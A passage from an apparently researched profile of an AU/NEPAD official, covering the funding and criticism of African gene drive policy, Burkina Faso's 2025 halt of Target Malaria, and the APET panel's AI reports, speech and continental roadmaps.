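### Who paid, and what the critics objected to

Open Philanthropy, an American funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for much of this work through two grants totalling $4.85 million. It recommended the first, of $2.35 million over three years, to help NEPAD support "the evaluation, preparation, and potential deployment" of gene drives. That grant covered training for regulators and study tours for politicians and scientists. The second, of $2.5 million over five years, went to AUDA-NEPAD in April 2020, according to Good Ventures' *African Union Development Agency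 — General Support (2020)*. Open Philanthropy also recommended $17.5 million for Target Malaria, which the Gates Foundation funds too.

These grants are central to the critics' case. The African Centre for Biodiversity, a South African campaign group, published a critique within months of APET's report. It objected that nobody could recall the technology and that its effects were unknown, according to *African Union's endorsement of unproven gene drive mosquitoes "misguided"* (2018) on GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM organisms. Another GMWatch article accuses African governments of abandoning their old leadership on precaution and attributes the change to corporate and military interests. *Neocolonial Experiment*, published by Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering, makes a similar point about AUDA-NEPAD's funding.

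*Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* credits the AU's stance with leading African states to adopt a common position in UN biodiversity talks. In November 2018 the talks produced strict rules on gene drives but no ban. Moloo (2018) notes that many African civil society organisations had wanted a full moratorium, and argues that the requirement to seek the "free, prior and informed consent" of affected communities was still undefined.

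NEPAD's supporters reply that Africans still make the decisions. In a contribution published by Unitaid, a global health agency, the AU stresses "African ownership" and notes that African ministers and the AU's Executive Council endorsed APET's recommendation. Open Philanthropy required that deployment happen only if it proved safe and ethical, regulators approved it and affected communities supported it. Okumu, the researcher on APET's list, argues in Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (August 2026) that countries should test the technology themselves instead of dismissing it because of rumours. He also stresses the harm of waiting. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, and Africa accounted for 95% of the burden.

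Donors probably strengthened a view that NEPAD already held, rather than buying the AU's position. The strongest evidence for this is that the biotechnology panel recommended co-evolving regulation in 2006, two years before the Gates Foundation helped start ABNE and long before Open Philanthropy's grants. The charge of military influence is even weaker in NEPAD's case, because the known funders of its gene drive work are philanthropies.

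The conflict of interest is a better objection. One funder paid both the developer of a product and the agency that trains the officials who will judge it. Even if every official acts honestly, the public has reason to doubt their decisions, and confidence was already low. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* cites a survey that suggested scientists might doubt their government's ability to regulate gene drives even in Nigeria, which has one of the continent's best-established regulatory systems.

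The critics are also right that consultation was narrow. Glover and colleagues reported that regional workshops had made it "evident" that Africa would welcome the technology. But the people APET lists as consulted were mostly officials from ministries and regulators, along with some scientists, and their support doesn't show what people in the affected villages wanted.

### Gene drive projects up to 2026

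Burkina Faso went furthest towards releasing gene-drive mosquitoes before it stopped. Target Malaria planned to proceed in stages, starting with modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. In 2018 the country's regulator approved a small release of sterile males. The African Centre for Biodiversity's *Latest GM & Biosafety Resources* includes a May 2019 appeal by African groups to stop that release, under the heading "we have the right to say no". The release went ahead that July.

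The next step used males that father almost only sons, again without a gene drive. Target Malaria reports that two national agencies and an ethics committee approved the release and that communities at the field sites agreed. On 11 August 2025 the team released about 16,000 mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt 2025, *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*). A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities. The research ministry announced that it had halted all the project's activities and would destroy the remaining samples (APAnews, *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*). A Burkinabe coalition that monitors biotechnology had campaigned against the release, and it welcomed the decision.

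NEPAD had presented Burkina Faso as a model because the country had passed its biosafety law quickly and its regulator had experience with modified mosquitoes. The formal process worked as designed, but the government overruled it. Better-trained regulators could not have prevented that, which suggests that NEPAD's programme put too much weight on technical capacity and too little on political and public consent.

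The halt also disrupted plans in Uganda, where scientists were working on their own modified mosquitoes, according to Nakkazi's *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (2025). A University of California team has prepared for a possible field trial in São Tomé and Príncipe, which would need government approval. Tanzania has become one of the most active countries in this research. At a conference in Arusha in June 2026, Dickson Lwetoijera of the Ifakara Health Institute presented a project to alter mosquitoes so that they can't transmit malaria, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

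APET has not changed its position on gene drives. It launched a second report on them at the AU summit in February 2025, six months before Burkina Faso's halt. The available summary, *AUDA-NEPAD launches the 2nd edition APET report on gene drives*, is by Mugoya, a Target Malaria employee, and lists nine recommendations. They include judging each project case by case, advancing it only when it meets set milestones, and monitoring mosquitoes after release. The panel also wants African-led companies with public and private shareholders to commercialise the technology. It is not known whether Ambali worked on this edition.

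In 2018 APET estimated that gene drives would take about ten years to be ready for field use, and expected most of the delay to come from regulation and consultation. By late 2026 no project was known to have released a gene drive mosquito in the wild in Africa, so widespread use by 2028 looks very unlikely.

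## The emerging technologies panel and his record on AI

APET chose ten technologies to study, including gene drives and artificial intelligence. Ambali helped set up the panel, ran its secretariat and is credited in its main AI texts. Nearly all of those texts were written collectively, so the best evidence of his own position on AI is a speech he gave in February 2024.

### How APET began and how it works

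In January 2016 the AU's heads of state asked NEPAD and the AU Commission to advise member states on new technologies, including the rules and ethical standards needed, and told NEPAD to set up a system for getting expert advice. That December Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, who chaired the Commission, appointed ten experts to the emerging technologies panel, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *African Union Commission Appoints High Level African Panel on Emerging Technologies* (2016). Calestous Juma, who had co-led the biotechnology panel, co-chaired the new one with Yaye Kène Gassama, a plant biotechnologist and former research minister of Senegal. Gassama became sole chair after Juma died in 2017. Most of the others worked in medicine, agriculture or environmental science. The member whose field was closest to AI was Oye Ibidapo-Obe, a Nigerian professor of systems engineering.

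Ambali was the press contact for the announcement. "There is no predetermined priority area," he said in *Panel formed to advise Africa on use of technologies* (2017). He added that the members had some freedom to consider the terms of reference "that we have proposed" and to plan their schedule. NEPAD's staff had therefore drafted the panel's remit before it met.

The panel used a survey to choose its ten technologies, which also included gene editing, 3D printing, water purification and better batteries. It studied them a few at a time, starting with gene drives, farm drones and small local power grids. For these three, it considered what Africans already knew about the technology, whether they had the capacity to use it, and what regulation and ethics required. Dugbazah's *The African Union High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies* reports the panel's view that Africa should not play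 a "waiting game" on rules for technologies that have not yet arrived. This is close to the biotechnology panel's idea of letting rules and technology develop together.

APET sends its reports to the chairperson of the AU Commission, who passes them on to the AU summit. Ministers and heads of state endorsed the first three reports in January 2018, according to Chikwamba in *The African Union Panel on Emerging Technologies*. At a meeting in Cairo that September, the panel chose AI, blockchain and batteries for study and approved a training programme, the Calestous Juma Executive Dialogue. The programme now brings senior officials, members of parliament and regulators together for three days at a time. AUDA-NEPAD's *APET endorse executive programme on innovation, emerging technologies* calls Ambali head of the APET Secretariat. He told the Cairo meeting that the programme would produce leaders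 who could advise governments on the technologies they asked about.

### Who wrote the AI texts

The secretariat helps draft APET's reports and combines outside experts' contributions, but AUDA-NEPAD attributes the conclusions and recommendations to the panel members alone. Ambali could therefore have drafted a recommendation he disagreed with or shaped one credited to others, so his name on a text doesn't show that he wrote or believed any particular sentence.

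APET's *AI for Africa*, published in August 2021, lists him in the secretariat and in a research and drafting team of 19. Eleven of the team worked at universities and six, including Ambali, at AUDA-NEPAD. Several were AI researchers, who are more likely than Ambali, a fish geneticist, to have written the technical chapters. According to a disclaimer, the findings are "entirely those of the authors" and may not represent the views of AUDA-NEPAD or AU member states.

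### The 2021 report

APET argued that AI could help African countries with farming, health care, schooling and public services, provided that Africans adapted it to their own needs. It warned governments against copying "made-in-the-North" policies. It also set targets:

- 400 African PhDs in AI, data science and related fields within five years
- AI policies in at least 30 African countries within five years
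- an AI centre of excellence in every African country by 2030

The PhD target was modest, about seven for each AU member state, and APET offered it only as an example of what countries could do. The first two targets fell due in August 2026, and it is not known whether Africa met either. As the starting point for the second, APET wrote that no African country had a specific AI strategy, but Mauritius had published one in 2018.

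APET proposed separate rules for AI in politics, warfare and health care, and tight restrictions on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. It wanted regulators to test AI systems on every population group that would use them. It also urged African countries to join the proposed ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

APET's report is inconsistent about the largest risks. In the second chapter, the panel dismisses "doomsday scenarios" of a grave and imminent danger to humanity as "fictional" and names unemployment and inequality as the greatest dangers in the short to medium term. Yet in the same passage it calls for urgent policies because breakthroughs are "notoriously hard to predict". A few pages later, it calls mass unemployment a myth with very little evidence behind it.

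The chapter also has a section on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, might threaten human existence. It presents both sides. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell are among those who fear that an AI able to improve itself could become far more intelligent than people before anyone knows how to keep it friendly, which researchers call the control problem. The sceptics include Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. APET notes that much of the criticism rests on AGI being unlikely to arrive soon. Such objections don't show that AGI would be safe, and they are weaker if it arrives sooner than the sceptics expect.

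Different people probably wrote these passages, and nobody reconciled them. It would be a mistake to quote "fictional" as Ambali's opinion.

### How the forecasts have held up

APET's forecasts were already old when it published them. It relied on four expert polls from 2012 and 2013, in which the median date for a 50% chance of AGI fell between 2040 and 2050. Parts of the text refer to June 2020 as a future date, so the team wrote them more than a year before publication and before large language models drew wide public attention.

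By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often completed software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. APET's assurance that for the foreseeable future only humans would offer creativity and strategic thinking now looks wrong. Its dates for AGI have held up better, because some experts still expect human-level AI around the middle of the century, though others think it could come within a few years.

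APET's dismissal of extreme risk has held up least well. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They could be mistaken, but a danger that leading researchers and developers take seriously is not fictional. APET had better reason to doubt that the danger was imminent in 2020.

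APET's practical priorities are easier to defend. London Business School's *AI for Africa* (2026), a roundtable report, identifies employment, infrastructure and regulation as particular difficulties for the continent. In TechCabal's *We need to focus on catching up rather than leading* (2025), Abejide Ade-Ibijola, a professor of AI at the Johannesburg Business School, warns that new AI systems could widen the inequalities they are meant to reduce. Countries also need much of the same capacity for everyday and extreme risks. A regulator with trained staff and the power to test AI systems is useful against both a biased lending program and something much more dangerous, so APET could have argued for that capacity without dismissing the extreme cases.

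### The 2023 post on ethics

APET's blog post *A New Dawn* (9 August 2023) pays more attention to deliberate misuse. It warns that AI can make hacking, surveillance and malicious software more effective, and that authoritarian governments could use AI against political rivals. It also objects that most money for African AI research comes from abroad, which can draw work away from African experts' priorities.

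They propose that each AU member state set up a body to oversee how people build and use AI, adopt a code of ethics for AI developers and users, and then work with the other states towards common legislation. They also want schools and universities to teach AI ethics, based mainly on African values and putting the needs of marginalised communities first. They don't explain which values they mean or what a regulator should do when those values conflict, which is a real problem for a continent of 55 states, especially if they are to share a law.

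Ambali is listed first among the post's six authors, all from the secretariat, but this is limited evidence of his own views. *Blogging for Impact* (Ambali, Dugbazah and colleagues, 2023) collects the year's posts and credits the same six people with the whole series, on subjects from orthopaedic care to cattle disease. Ambali's name probably comes first because he was the most senior. The six also published the posts on the panel's behalf, not as personal opinion.

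Some of the references are also careless. For example, the source cited for a claim about Africa's potential to lead in ethical AI is a news article on medical students' attitudes.

### His speech of February 2024

On 29 February 2024 Ambali, a senior adviser in AUDA-NEPAD's science office, opened the agency's meeting on AI. According to AUDA-NEPAD's *Taking A Continental Leap Towards A Technologically Empowered Africa*, he stressed that AI and robotics could advance the continent. He said AUDA-NEPAD's role was to bring science, policy and innovation together so that Africa would be a leader in the digital economy and not just a consumer.

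He gave the meeting three aims. The first was to promote responsible use of AI, which he described as ethical, transparent and accountable. The second was to help policymakers understand AI and put it to use together with private companies. The third was to deal with myths, misconceptions and policy problems, partly by connecting researchers with the people their work affects. He then presented the six pillars of a draft roadmap for the continent:

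- education and skills
- digital infrastructure and data
- good conditions for developing and using AI
- an economy that benefits from AI
- lasting partnerships
- monitoring and evaluation

This is the most direct evidence of what Ambali thinks about AI, because it attributes these points to him by name. It is still a paraphrase, and it comes from his own office. The byline lists the same six people as the 2023 post, again with Ambali first. He had every chance to correct it, so it is a good guide to the position he wanted on record. Its report that his closing remarks left the audience with "a profound sense of unity" is much less reliable.

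The speech, as reported, is optimistic and practical. Ambali asked for responsible use but named no specific danger, such as job losses, surveillance or loss of control over advanced AI. It is unclear from the account which myths he meant, so the remark may or may not relate to the "doomsday" passage of 2021. In the 2021 report, that word covered fears about jobs as well as fears of superintelligent machines.

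His hope that Africa would lead was a long-standing theme of the panel, which wrote in 2021 that Africans should create AI and not only consume it. Ade-Ibijola disagrees and argues that Africa should concentrate on catching up. Africa has 2.5% of the global AI market, according to TechCabal, so Ade-Ibijola is right if leading means building the most powerful models. African researchers have a better chance of leading in narrower areas, such as software for African languages or local crop diseases. The two men may not disagree much in practice, because the first two of Ambali's pillars consist of training people, extending networks and collecting data, which a country would also do to catch up.

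### From white paper to roadmap

A white paper setting out policy options, AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa*, was also presented at the meeting. It is dated April 2024 in its heading and June 2023 inside, and it lists Ambali both in the secretariat and among the experts and researchers. Barbara Glover, a colleague in the secretariat who spoke after him, said the white paper and the roadmap had taken two years of joint work.

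The white paper's most concrete proposal is an AU fund of US$100 million over five years, with 70% for AI start-ups and 30% for research. Split evenly, the fund would give each member state about US$360,000 a year. The white paper cites France's €1.5 billion investment in AI as an example to learn from. AUDA-NEPAD also proposed a continental research institute, an institute for digital entrepreneurs and a committee to monitor AI projects.

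The general approach was to promote the use of AI while addressing the risks of "certain uses". AUDA-NEPAD took the wording almost directly from the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, including an invitation to contribute to "the Commission's future decision-making". Borrowing a sensible aim is harmless in itself, but it goes against APET's own warning about copying foreign frameworks. It is also another reason not to attribute the wording to Ambali.

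In August 2023 APET wrote that it was preparing the AU's continental strategy on AI, and parts of the white paper still describe it as a "Continental Strategy". By February 2024 AUDA-NEPAD was describing its draft roadmap only as a contribution towards such a strategy. The AU Commission then produced the official *Continental AI Strategy*, which the AU's Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. AUDA-NEPAD issued a new version of the roadmap in February 2025 as a "complementary resource" for carrying out the Commission's strategy.

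| Document | Date | Period covered | Main structure | Where it lists Ambali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUDA-NEPAD white paper | June 2023 or April 2024 | Not given | Policy options | Secretariat; experts and researchers |
| AUDA-NEPAD draft roadmap | February 2024 | 2024–2033 | Six pillars | Secretariat; researchers |
| AU Commission's *Continental AI Strategy* | July 2024 | 2025–2030 | Five focus areas | Not known |
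| AUDA-NEPAD roadmap | February 2025 | 2025–2030 | Six pillars (five in the summary) | Researchers only |

The Commission's strategy and the roadmap overlap a good deal, and both call for skills, investment and cooperation between countries. They differ most clearly on risk. The Commission made reducing it one of five focus areas, alongside using AI's benefits, building capabilities, attracting investment and cooperating. None of the roadmap's six pillars is mainly about risk, which AUDA-NEPAD deals with under regulation and monitoring. It is not known how much of APET's draft the Commission used, or whether Ambali had any part in the official strategy.

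The 2025 roadmap is more of a work plan than the draft was. Governments would set up regulators, start pilot projects and expand AI education by 2027, then extend AI across the main sectors of the economy by 2030. AUDA-NEPAD kept the idea of an AU investment fund and added a public dashboard to track each country's progress and a council to advise on ethics and risk. The editing is uneven. The table of contents lists all six pillars from Ambali's speech, but the summary omits the one on the economy.

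The 2025 roadmap also moves Ambali from the secretariat to the end of the list of researchers, where he appears as "Malawi, HDRAS", an affiliation that his public profiles don't mention. The editors had updated several other people's affiliations since the draft, so he probably did change posts, most likely leaving AUDA-NEPAD between his speech in February 2024 and the new roadmap a year later. The credit may be for work he did before he left. The speech remains his latest known public statement on AI.
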